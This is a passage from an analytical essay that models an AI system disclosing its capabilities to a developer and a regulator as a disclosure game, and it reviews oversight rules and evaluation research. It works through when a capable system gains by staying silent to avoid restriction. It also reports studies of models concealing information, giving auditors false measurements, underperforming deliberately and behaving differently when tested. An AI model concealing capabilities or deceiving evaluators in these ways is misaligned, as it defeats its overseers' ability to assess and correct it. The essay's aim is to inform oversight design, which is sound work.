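If each receiver instead has a less decisive test, one that is independent and points to the true type two times in three, no interpretation of silence makes both types certify. At an interim belief of 0.45, for example, each receiver follows its own test, and silence gives either type a payoff of about −1.3. The regulator misses a capable system, and the developer a weak one, often enough that the system prefers the risk of staying silent to certifying. The helpful example also gave the regulator a check that no capable system could pass. That is the less believable half of the example, because an AI system's inability is so hard to prove.

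#### Different explanations of the silence

Even if the receivers agree on the prior and all the evidence, they can disagree about why the system said nothing. An engineer at the developer might think silence comes from weak models that fail to produce a usable report, while an official used to evasive companies might think it comes from capable models with something to hide. At a prior of 0.4, the developer would shelve if it thought weak systems were more than about 1.6 times as likely as capable ones to fall silent. The regulator would restrict if it thought capable systems were more than 2.25 times as likely as weak ones to do so. If both conditions held, public revelation in Case B would work.

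Sequential equilibrium excludes this by assumption. The assumption is reasonable when both receivers have watched many similar systems and know how often each kind fails to report. It is less justified when a silence has never happened before, which is the situation the condition governs. The prediction of mutual subversion is therefore reliable for receivers who share their data and experience, but doubtful for institutions that have learned about AI systems separately.

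### Three types and unproven statements

Cheap talk can produce a milder form of mutual subversion. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gives the sender three types and finds cases in which the sender can credibly convey some information to each receiver in private but none in public. The example is someone who explains a plan to two potential sponsors who share the general aim but hold opposite views on how to carry it out.

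In McLean's cases, the sender reveals only part of its information in private, and this must be so when payoffs add up across receivers. Suppose every type honestly reveals itself to each receiver in private. Then no type gains from either receiver by imitating another type, so none gains by imitating it in front of both. Full revelation in both private channels therefore carries over to the public one, whatever the number of types. This argument fails with certification because a type that withholds its proof sends a message that no type was supposed to send, rather than imitating another type. The two receivers' private responses to that message may require incompatible beliefs.

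With partial revelation, private messages can group types differently for each receiver. For example, the developer might learn only that a system is not at the lowest level, and the regulator only that it is not at the highest. If the messages were public, both receivers would hear both and know that the system is in the middle. That may change what they do, and therefore the system's incentive to be honest.

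McLean also lets the sender choose between public and private talk after learning its type. With three types, the sender can sometimes do better than if the channel could not depend on its type, even though the choice reveals information about that type. All the players prefer the more informative equilibria in private, but the sender may prefer to reveal less in public. With three receivers, one may be able to believe the sender only if the other two are also present. McLean's example is a politician who is tempted to flatter voters and stays honest only because foreign investors and the European Union are both listening.

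### Proof before investors and an opponent

Accounting researchers had already studied provable statements to two audiences with different interests. In Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model, a firm can truthfully disclose news to the stock market, but good news may provoke an opponent, such as a competitor, into an action that costs the firm money. In a related model that Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton published the same year, the opponent is a firm that may enter the market. The firm disclosing the news faces a conflict like the AI system's, with investors in place of the developer and the opponent in place of the regulator.

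*Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) sets out a simple form of Wagenhofer's model. The firm knows its value y and either discloses it to everyone or stays silent. Investors price the firm at the value they expect. The opponent acts if it expects the value to be at least K, and its action costs the firm C. If the firm stays silent, investors and the opponent hold the same belief about y. When disclosure itself is free, an equilibrium with full disclosure always exists.

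This result differs from Case B, even though two audiences observe the same public silence in both settings. A firm cares about its price and the opponent's action, which depend only on what others believe, so all firms agree on which belief would be worst. Investors and the opponent can interpret silence as that worst value, and then no firm gains by hiding. In Case B, a capable system would rather be taken for a weak one and a weak system for a capable one, so no shared belief about the type is bad enough to deter both from staying silent.

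Wagenhofer's model can also have equilibria with partial disclosure, in which the silent firms come from two separate ranges. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, K = 0.7 and C = 0.5, calculation from Suijs's version gives an equilibrium in which firms worth less than 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent. The average value of a silent firm is then 0.4, which is too low to provoke the opponent. A firm worth 0.8 would be priced at 0.8 if it disclosed but would lose 0.5 to the opponent, so it prefers to stay silent and be priced at 0.4. Firms worth between 0.4 and 0.7 disclose because they can do so without provoking the opponent, and those worth more than 0.9 disclose because their higher price more than makes up for the loss.

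The opponent cannot tell whether a silent firm has bad news or is avoiding a fight, so good firms can stay silent and hide among the poor ones. Dangerous AI systems can likewise hide among harmless ones that stay silent in public.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of disclosing, such as an auditor's fee, and finds that any such cost rules out full disclosure, because firms whose values are close to the worst reading of silence would gain less from disclosing than it costs. The cost also allows an equilibrium in which every firm stays silent, which was impossible in Wagenhofer's model. If disclosure costs 0.1 and values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, this happens when K lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and the opponent's action costs the firm at least 0.4. A silent firm is priced at 0.5, and the opponent does not act. A firm worth 0.58 would end up with 0.48 if it disclosed, and even the best firm would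 get at most 0.5. An expensive certificate and a hostile second audience can therefore together suppress information that would be disclosed if only one of them were present.

### An experiment that varied both proof and privacy

Ertac, Koçkesen and Ozdemir (2016), in *The Role of Verifiability and Privacy in the Strategic Provision of Performance Feedback*, compared private and public messages with and without proof. They recruited 132 people, mostly undergraduates at two Turkish universities, and divided them into groups of one principal and two agents. Each agent spent two minutes on sums or general knowledge questions and succeeded if their score reached a randomly chosen target. Only the principal saw who had succeeded.

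The principal could then give the agents feedback before a second round. Agents stated how likely they thought they were to succeed in that round, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. The higher the probability an agent stated, the more likely the agent was to attempt the second task instead of leaving the prize to chance. The principal earned extra only if both agents attempted it, so the principal wanted both to be confident.

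Everyone went through five treatments. In one, a computer told each agent the truth. In the other four, the principal gave feedback that was private or public, and either verifiable or not. Verifiable feedback had to be true, but the principal could withhold it. When verifiable feedback was public, the principal had to reveal both agents' results or neither.

Theory predicts that private verifiable feedback is fully informative, because a principal can always prove a success and agents should therefore read silence as failure. Private feedback without proof should tell them nothing. With public proof, full disclosure is one equilibrium, but there can be another in which the principal discloses only when both agents have succeeded. In the researchers' example, success and failure are equally likely, and an agent's action is 7 if it knows it succeeded and 1 if it knows it failed. If the principal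 discloses only double successes, silence means each agent has a 1/3 chance of having succeeded, so each takes an action of 3. The principal's payoff is proportional to the product of the two actions. When one agent has succeeded and the other has failed, the principal stays silent because silence yields 3 × 3 = 9 and disclosure yields 7 × 1 = 7.

Ertac and colleagues compare the reasoning behind this equilibrium to Koessler's mutual subversion. The likeness is only partial, since full disclosure remains an equilibrium in their game but not in Case B, and their principal wants the same thing from both agents. In both games, though, a public certificate cannot inform one receiver without informing the other.

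The results supported the main predictions. Agents' beliefs moved towards the truth when feedback was verifiable and did not when it was unverifiable, and private verifiable feedback came closest to the computer's truthful messages. Principals revealed successes 97% of the time when proof was private and 82% when it was public, a statistically significant difference. They revealed failures somewhat more often in public (57%) than in private (44%). However, the disadvantage of public proof was small. Public verifiable feedback differed from truthful feedback only for agents who had succeeded, and that difference was weak.

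The subjects differed from the theory's receivers in two ways. Agents who got no feedback did not significantly lower their estimates in any treatment, although with verifiable feedback they should have suspected failure. When feedback was public, agents who received good news were less encouraged by it if the other agent had also received good news, even though the other's result had no bearing on their own. This effect was stronger when feedback was unverifiable, where there is some reason for it, since a principal who praises everyone may be lying. The first finding matters more for Case B. Private certificates inform both receivers there only because each treats silence as the answer the system would least like, and these subjects mostly did not interpret silence that way.

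### When only one type can prove itself

Mutual subversion requires that the AI system be able to prove H when it is capable and L when it is weak. The developer can then safely interpret silence as L, since a capable system could prove otherwise, and the regulator can safely interpret silence as H, since a weak system could prove otherwise. If the system can prove H but not L, the regulator's interpretation is no longer safe and mutual subversion fails.

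When only H is provable, public full revelation is possible exactly when v_H + w_H ≥ 0. The common belief condition has no effect because weak systems are expected to be silent, so both receivers can interpret silence using Bayes' rule alone.

Both private channels work only if v_H and w_H are at least zero. Their sum is then at least zero, so mutual subversion, like mutual discipline, is impossible here. If only L is provable, the same argument applies to v_L and w_L. With a single provable type, one receiver can discipline or subvert communication with the other, but neither effect can be mutual. These results are also calculated from the running game.

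In Case B, adding a good certificate of inability to a certificate of H would therefore let the regulator learn the type in private, where it previously could not, but would leave the public channel as uninformative as before. In Case A, a public statement can inform both receivers under every evidence structure, even when nothing is provable, and proof adds the possibility of informing them separately. The table shows where full revelation is possible, and its private columns apply to both cases.

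| Evidence structure | Private, developer | Private, regulator | Public, Case A | Public, Case B | Name in Case A | Name in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing provable | no | no | yes | no | mutual discipline | no communication |
| Both types provable | yes | yes | yes | no | full communication | mutual subversion |
| Only H provable | yes | no | yes | no | one-sided discipline | subversion |
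| Only L provable | no | yes | yes | no | one-sided discipline | subversion |

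## Combined channels, forwarded certificates and the arrangements in use

An AI system can combine a public report with a confidential briefing by publishing an outline and giving the detail to one receiver. The developer can pass on what it learned in confidence, and the regulator can infer part of it from the developer's actions. Real disclosure rules mix private and public channels in all of these ways.

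### A public outline with private detail

Goltsman and Pavlov also study a sender that makes a public statement and then speaks to each receiver alone. With cheap talk, the sender's best equilibrium can be strictly better than with one channel, and it is never worse, because the receivers can always ignore one of the stages.

Their example uses biases of 0 and 1/4. Suppose the developer has no bias, so it wants the same release as the system, and the regulator wants to be stricter than the system would like by 1/4. In the combined plan, the system first announces whether its capability θ is below or above 0.732 (exactly √3 − 1). It then tells the developer the exact value in private, but only if θ is above the cutoff. The regulator learns only what is announced. The system's average loss is about 0.129, compared with 0.135 for public talk alone and 0.146 for private talk alone.

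Private messages alone could not produce this result. If a system exactly at the cutoff says "above", the developer does what the system wants, but the regulator, which knows only that θ lies between 0.732 and 1, chooses an action of about 1.12. In private, the system could tell the developer the truth and tell the regulator "below", which would lower the regulator's action to about 0.62, much closer to the 0.732 that the system wants. The public announcement rules this out because the developer hears the same "below" as the regulator and ignores anything the system adds.

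The system leaves the developer uninformed after "below", even though the two have identical interests, because this makes the announcement credible. If the system told the developer θ exactly in both cases, the announcement would affect only the regulator. The earlier formula for the cutoff, c = 1/2 + 2b, would then give c = 1, and every system would say "below". Leaving the developer uninformed gives systems above the cutoff a reason not to say "below". In their 2008 working paper, Goltsman and Pavlov call this a second, subtler advantage of combining channels, since what the sender will later say in private can give it a reason to be honest in public.

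Combined messages can convey information when each channel alone conveys none, for example when both receivers have a bias of 1/4. The system tells both receivers whether θ lies between about 0.021 and 0.932. If it does not, the system tells only one receiver whether θ is above or below that range. This reduces the sender's average loss only slightly, from about 0.29 to about 0.27, and real developers are unlikely to use such a plan.

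Such plans seem less useful in Farrell and Gibbons's model, which has two types. For every combined equilibrium that Goltsman and Pavlov could find in it, a purely private or purely public equilibrium was equivalent or better for everyone.

With certificates, adding a private channel can reduce what the regulator learns. The developer can ignore private talk, but a certificate of H proves the system's type. In Case A with only H provable, a capable system that has only a public channel publishes its proof and gets 2. If it can also brief the developer privately, it can show the certificate there and publish nothing. The regulator then sees the same thing it would see from a weak system and leaves the capable system alone, so the capable system gets 3. Full public disclosure is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and the public channel informs the regulator only if the system cannot prove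 its ability to the developer privately.

If both types are provable, the extra channel does no such harm. Each receiver can interpret silence sceptically, as it would in private, and full revelation remains possible in both cases.

### When the developer can forward the proof

Suppose the system deals only with the developer, which can pass any certificate on to the regulator. So far the regulator's decision has not affected the developer, but now the developer loses 2 whenever the regulator restricts the system. The developer's own threshold stays at 0.3, because this loss does not depend on whether it deploys. The developer is now a sender too, and it always wants the regulator to believe L.

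If both types are provable and the regulator knows that the developer holds the proof, the unraveling argument applies. A developer with a certificate of L forwards it, so the regulator takes a missing certificate to mean H. The weak system has a reason to supply the certificate, because the developer would infer L from the system's silence anyway and the forwarded proof earns the system 3 from the regulator in Case A and 1 in Case B.

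The regulator may not know whether the developer has any proof, as in Dye's model of the manager who may have no news. Let q be the probability that the developer has proof, whatever the type. The regulator receives nothing if the system is capable, or if it is weak and the developer has no proof. The probability of H after silence is therefore

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6(1 − q)).

This probability exceeds the regulator's threshold of 0.6 when q is above 5/9. If q is 0.5, the probability is 0.57, and every capable system escapes restriction. If q is 0.6, the probability is 0.625, and the regulator restricts every system for which it has received no certificate. That includes weak systems whose developers have no proof, which make up 24% of all systems. With a lower prior, q must be higher for the regulator to restrict these systems. At a prior of 0.2, it must exceed 5/6.

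A developer with a capable system therefore gains if the regulator thinks the developer has done little testing. Requiring every developer to run a specified test raises q and removes that excuse. But q is unlikely to be high for AI systems, because developers can rarely prove that a system lacks an ability.

When only H is provable, the developer never volunteers the proof. A developer with a weak system has nothing to forward, so the regulator cannot treat silence as suspicious. It keeps its prior of 0.4 and leaves every system alone. To learn the type from the developer, the regulator needs a duty to report, backed by an expected penalty greater than 2. If it detects one concealment in four, the penalty itself must exceed 8, more than the 7 the developer gains from deploying a capable system.

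A system that foresees forwarding will consider it before proving anything. Let f be the probability that its proof reaches the regulator, whether through a leak or because the law requires it. A capable system that proves H to the developer expects a payoff of v_H + f × w_H. If it stays silent and the developer takes silence to mean L, it gets 0. In Case A, proof yields 3 − f, so the system prefers proof to being shelved even if forwarding is certain. In Case B, proof yields 1 − 3f, so the system stays silent once f exceeds 1/3. When f is 1, the condition for disclosure is v_H + w_H ≥ 0, the same as for a public message.

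With a duty to report, the regulator can therefore learn the type in Case A. In Case B, the duty leads the capable system to tell the developer nothing, so the developer loses information and the regulator gains none. Even in Case A, the duty strengthens the silent equilibrium. At a prior of 0.4, a capable system gets 3 if both types stay silent and only 2 if it proves H to a developer that must report it.

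The scope of the duty to forward matters when both types are provable. If the developer forwards only what suits it, a regulator that receives nothing can infer H, while a developer that receives nothing infers L. Both can then learn the type, even in Case B. If the developer must forward everything, including the fact that it received no certificate, both receivers observe the same silence and know that they do. Mutual subversion then returns under the common belief condition.

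### What the regulator can infer from deployment

Even if a developer forwards nothing to the regulator, its deployment decision can reveal what it knows. Suppose the regulator decides after seeing whether the developer deploys the system. If the developer always learns the system's type, it deploys only capable systems, so the regulator can restrict every deployed system.

If the developer learns the type with probability k and otherwise deploys because the prior is above its threshold, it deploys every capable system and a share 1 − k of the weak ones. The calculation is the same as for withheld proof, with k in place of q, so the regulator restricts deployed systems when it thinks k is above 5/9. In practice, launches also depend on competitors, prices and available hardware, so a regulator would learn less from them than this calculation suggests.

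The possibility of this inference can deter the system from using a private channel even if it trusts the developer to keep a secret. In Case B, a capable system that proves H gains 1 from deployment but then loses 3 when the regulator makes the inference. It would rather stay silent and be shelved, which gives it 0.

To hide what it has learned, the developer would have to deploy some systems it knows are weak, giving up 3 each time. It could also use a capable system only inside the company, where the regulator sees no launch.

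### Who sees what under current rules

The rules in force in late 2026 mostly govern the second link in this chain, where the company discloses information, by choice or because it has to, to an authority, an outside assessor or the public. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, and companies can use its commitments to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Outside assessors also work within the companies under private agreements, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe.

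| Arrangement | Who sees more than the public | What the public sees | What the company can hold back from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards or expose commercial secrets |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | A safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details |
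| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff | METR's assessments | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six Apollo staff | Two reports | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI will not confirm |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Transluce's embedded staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | A report on released models | Other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

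All five arrangements pair a public account with a more detailed private one. Under the EU code, a company gives the AI Office a detailed report on a model's systemic risks when it releases the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, since limited time, information and access can make an evaluation less rigorous.

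SB 53 puts more into the public channel. Large developers must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model. If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so readers can see that something is missing and often why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason not to lie but does not prove that their statements are true.

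The confidential reports required by SB 53 give the regulator information it could not infer from a model's launch. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents can include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls.

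The strength of these duties depends on the penalties for breaching them. For developers with annual revenues above $500 million, SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Unless a company also fears for its reputation, a fine of that size will rarely outweigh the cost of a restriction on its main product. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models.

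### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives assessors deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's six staff have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

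The companies worry about rivals as well as regulators. In The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations say the companies fear that assessors could carry trade secrets to other laboratories. The parties discussed measures that included having the companies' employees watch the assessors at work. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, so that even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. These measures are meant to keep private messages from rivals, who are a hostile second audience like the opponent in Wagenhofer's model.

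Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in the agreed categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Without METR's comment, readers could not tell whether a redaction hides a training method or an alarming result. Assessors on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, however, need the company's approval to publish. If no report appears, outsiders may not know whether the assessor found nothing or Anthropic refused permission.

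*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an earlier METR review, gives METR's main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence under a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than its right over the six embedded staff. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up too.

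METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version understated how much AI was accelerating research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

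A sceptical reader would have come close to the private figure by taking "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean almost 2, but could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned this in November, so a regulator that relied on the public report would have had the weaker account for more than two months.

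OpenAI's agreements contain more restrictions. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to confirm harmless facts.

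The research group Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public and a regulator can infer the least about those models from deployment.

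Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time for the company to fix findings before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. In the game, though, a certificate that arrives after the regulator has acted is no better than no certificate. Until publication, the regulator has only its prior and whatever it can infer from the developer's behaviour.

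Critics also object to limits on informal contact. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging and that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards yet exist for such work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. These limits reduce f, the chance that something the company would prefer to keep private reaches anyone else. They protect trade secrets but make it harder for an assessor to discover that the company has evidence it has not shown.

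An assessor that sees everything and publishes only a conclusion resembles the mediator in Roger Myerson's work on communication. Goltsman and Pavlov explain that a neutral mediator can reproduce the outcome of any other way of communicating by taking a secret report from the sender and recommending an action to each receiver. This works because the mediator follows a fixed rule that everyone knows. An assessor can play a similar part only to the extent that the company cannot change what the assessor sees or may say.

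### What Claude may report outside Anthropic

None of these agreements calls for the AI system itself to report to a regulator. In its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in their training, Anthropic asks Claude to basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outside parties without permission for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Anthropic accepts that an AI could in principle be right to make such a report if the misconduct is severe, the outside party is appropriate, and the AI has exhausted other options.

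Under the constitution, Claude may use a reporting channel opened for it by someone with the authority to do so. It should also tell the people it works for about rogue behaviour by itself or other AIs, even if they have not asked, and should not deceive anyone. The passage on outside reporting concerns misconduct, but a model that followed it would be unlikely to send a regulator an unauthorised account of its own capabilities.

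In the game's terms, such a system has a channel to the developer but none to the regulator unless the developer opens one. Without that channel, the system's proofs reach the regulator only if someone forwards them. An assessor who tests the model directly provides another route. For example, OpenAI's agreement with METR lets METR run versions of a model saved during training. If one of them succeeds at a difficult task, METR has seen a certificate of H for itself, although the agreement still affects how much of that evidence it can publish.

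## Does an AI system fit the role of the sender?

The theory comes from models of firms, politicians and experts. No published study appears to apply a two-audience disclosure model directly to an AI system, so applying one here is an inference. Among related work, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman and Milgrom's argument to AI firms and their users rather than to an AI system. It argues that firms can gain more by seeming trustworthy than by giving users something to check. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the three parties in a regulation game, but none of them has a capability it could hide. The system in Bergemann and colleagues' model has such a capability, but there is only one receiver.

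Whether the inference is sound depends on how well real systems match the model's assumptions about the sender.

### Does it know its own capability?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then compared the estimates with the results. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

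The researchers also offered each model nine contracts in a row. A solved task earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, and the model could solve about half the tasks. GPT-4.1 hardly changed which contracts it accepted and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half of them and made a profit, mostly by becoming more cautious rather than better at choosing. All the models chose fairly rationally given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. On 499 longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

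The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models have overtaken them, but greater capability does not reliably bring self-knowledge. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) found in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* that models were generally poor at predicting whether a question would be hard for them or whether they would refuse it, and that larger models were not consistently better.

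*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared 12 models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact questions. Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its own behaviour about as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Newer models from three leading laboratories were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

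One of the nine evaluations measured capability across subjects. Other models' average results predicted a model's strong and weak subjects with a correlation of 0.83, while the model's own predictions reached 0.43 even when it was shown the questions. A regulator with results from many models may therefore predict the pattern of a system's abilities better than the system can. Other models' results are less useful for predicting an ability that no earlier model had.

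In the two-type game, the system needs to know only whether it can find serious software flaws, which is less than these studies require of it. It can find out by trying, and a successful attempt also gives it the certificate. But if H covers every set of prompts and tools available to users, the system may not know its type either, because nobody has tried them all.

Overconfidence matters most when nothing is provable. In Case A, at a prior of 0.4, suppose that capable systems know their type but a share e of weak systems wrongly believe they are capable. If each system publicly says what it believes, the probability of H after "high" is

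0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6e).

The regulator restricts only if this is above 0.6, so e must be below 4/9. If e is larger, saying "high" leads to deployment without restriction, so every system says it and the statement is uninformative.

Certificates solve this problem, because a weak system that overrates its abilities will fail to produce one. They do not help when a capable system underrates its abilities and never tries to produce one. That system is like Dye's manager who has no news, so a developer that receives no certificate cannot tell whether the system is weak, secretive or unaware of what it can do.

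### Does it care what each receiver believes?

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes close to testing this in a controlled experiment. An AI trading agent receives confidential news of a merger, trades on it, and must later say whether it had the news. The researchers varied whether the manager reading the answer already knew the truth, and kept the payoff neutral. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in a Gemma model and 13 points higher in a Qwen model. These models' choices therefore depended on whether they could mislead the manager.

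The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, and only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. But the payoffs v_H and w_H are supposed to stay the same however a receiver phrases its question.

Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes behaviour closer to the running example. In tests, GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, and sometimes underperformed to keep capabilities that served a long-term goal. How deceptive it was depended strongly on the goals in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Whoever writes the prompt may therefore determine some of the payoffs.

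If preferences vary from one deployment to the next, the receivers no longer know which game they are playing. Let a be the share of systems with the payoffs of Case A, let the rest have those of Case B, and suppose that nothing is provable. If the receivers act on public statements, Case A systems tell the truth and Case B systems lie. At a prior of 0.4, the regulator restricts after hearing "high" only if a is above 9/13, or about 0.69. The developer shelves after hearing "low" if a is above about 0.61. Public statements can still guide both receivers if about seven systems in ten have the payoffs of Case A, but neither receiver learns the type for certain.

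### Would honesty remove the problem?

A developer could object that it trains its systems to be honest, so they will not act strategically. If a system always volunteered the truth, both receivers would learn the same information whether the channels were private or public.

Recent models have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra misrepresented its work in coding tasks about a quarter as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for its tests, and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested, so Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

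An honest system can also be wrong about itself. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered questions about their usual behaviour. In 96.4% of the answers, they said that they explicitly admit mistakes, but in actual tasks they did so 22.9% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Neither result shows that the models meant to deceive anyone, but a receiver that relied on their answers would be misled.

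Suppose everyone knows that a system never says anything false but may decline to answer. The statement "I am capable" then proves that the system is type H, and "I am not capable" proves that it is type L, which a capability test cannot prove. Because both types are provable, only private channels can inform both receivers in Case B. Training a system not to lie, without training it to volunteer information, can therefore make the choice of channel more important.

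Private reports can help a regulator even if some AI systems are dishonest. If nine systems in ten always answer truthfully and the rest say whatever benefits them, a regulator that asks privately will hear "low" from every weak system and from a tenth of the capable ones. With a prior of 0.4, the probability of H after "low" is about 0.06. The regulator correctly restricts nine capable systems in ten, whereas it would restrict none if no systems were honest.

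### Can it tell its audiences apart?

Models adjust to their readers. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that answers to the same question can depend on the identity suggested by the user's writing. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models wrote longer messages when told they had an audience and used more varied words when told that someone was monitoring them. In *The Quine Test* (2026), a model asked to describe itself could refuse if told that the description would be used to run another system, although it accepted the same request when it did not know the purpose.

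Some evidence concerns whether models can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Apollo found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's test runs at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. In *SayDo* (2026), where models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This comparison does not show that test awareness caused the difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response to the test, then went ahead with the hazardous task.

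Other findings are also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which changing a model's awareness of tests shifted its behaviour, though by different amounts and in different directions across models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in models' reasoning and found at most small effects on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

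A system that recognises a test may still misjudge what the examiner wants. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the test but was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples. In the disclosure game, the system must also know whether the examiner works for the developer or the regulator. This could be hard to tell, because government testers and developers may use similar tasks.

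If the system cannot tell whether the developer or the regulator is asking, it has to weigh both possibilities. Let d be the probability it assigns to the developer. In Case A, when nothing is provable, a capable system tells the truth if 3d − (1 − d) ≥ 0, and a weak system does so if −d + 3(1 − d) ≥ 0. Both conditions hold when d is between 1/4 and 3/4, so an anonymous private interview can make the system tell the truth, as a public hearing would.

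Hiding the receiver's identity can do harm in Case B. Suppose both types are provable and the system thinks either receiver is equally likely to be asking. It then makes the same choice about whether to stay silent whoever is asking, so the common belief condition applies in private too. Private certificates that could have informed both receivers no longer do. A regulator should therefore hide its identity from a Case A system but not from a Case B system that can prove both types.

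### Who chooses the evidence?

Developers and outside evaluators usually choose the tests. Anthropic assessed how far Claude Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research, and METR's external tests gave results consistent with Anthropic's. Apollo Research tested Meta's model Muse Spark for behaviours including deliberate underperformance, according to *Scheming research*. OpenAI wrote some of Astra's alignment tests after training finished, so the model could not have trained on them.

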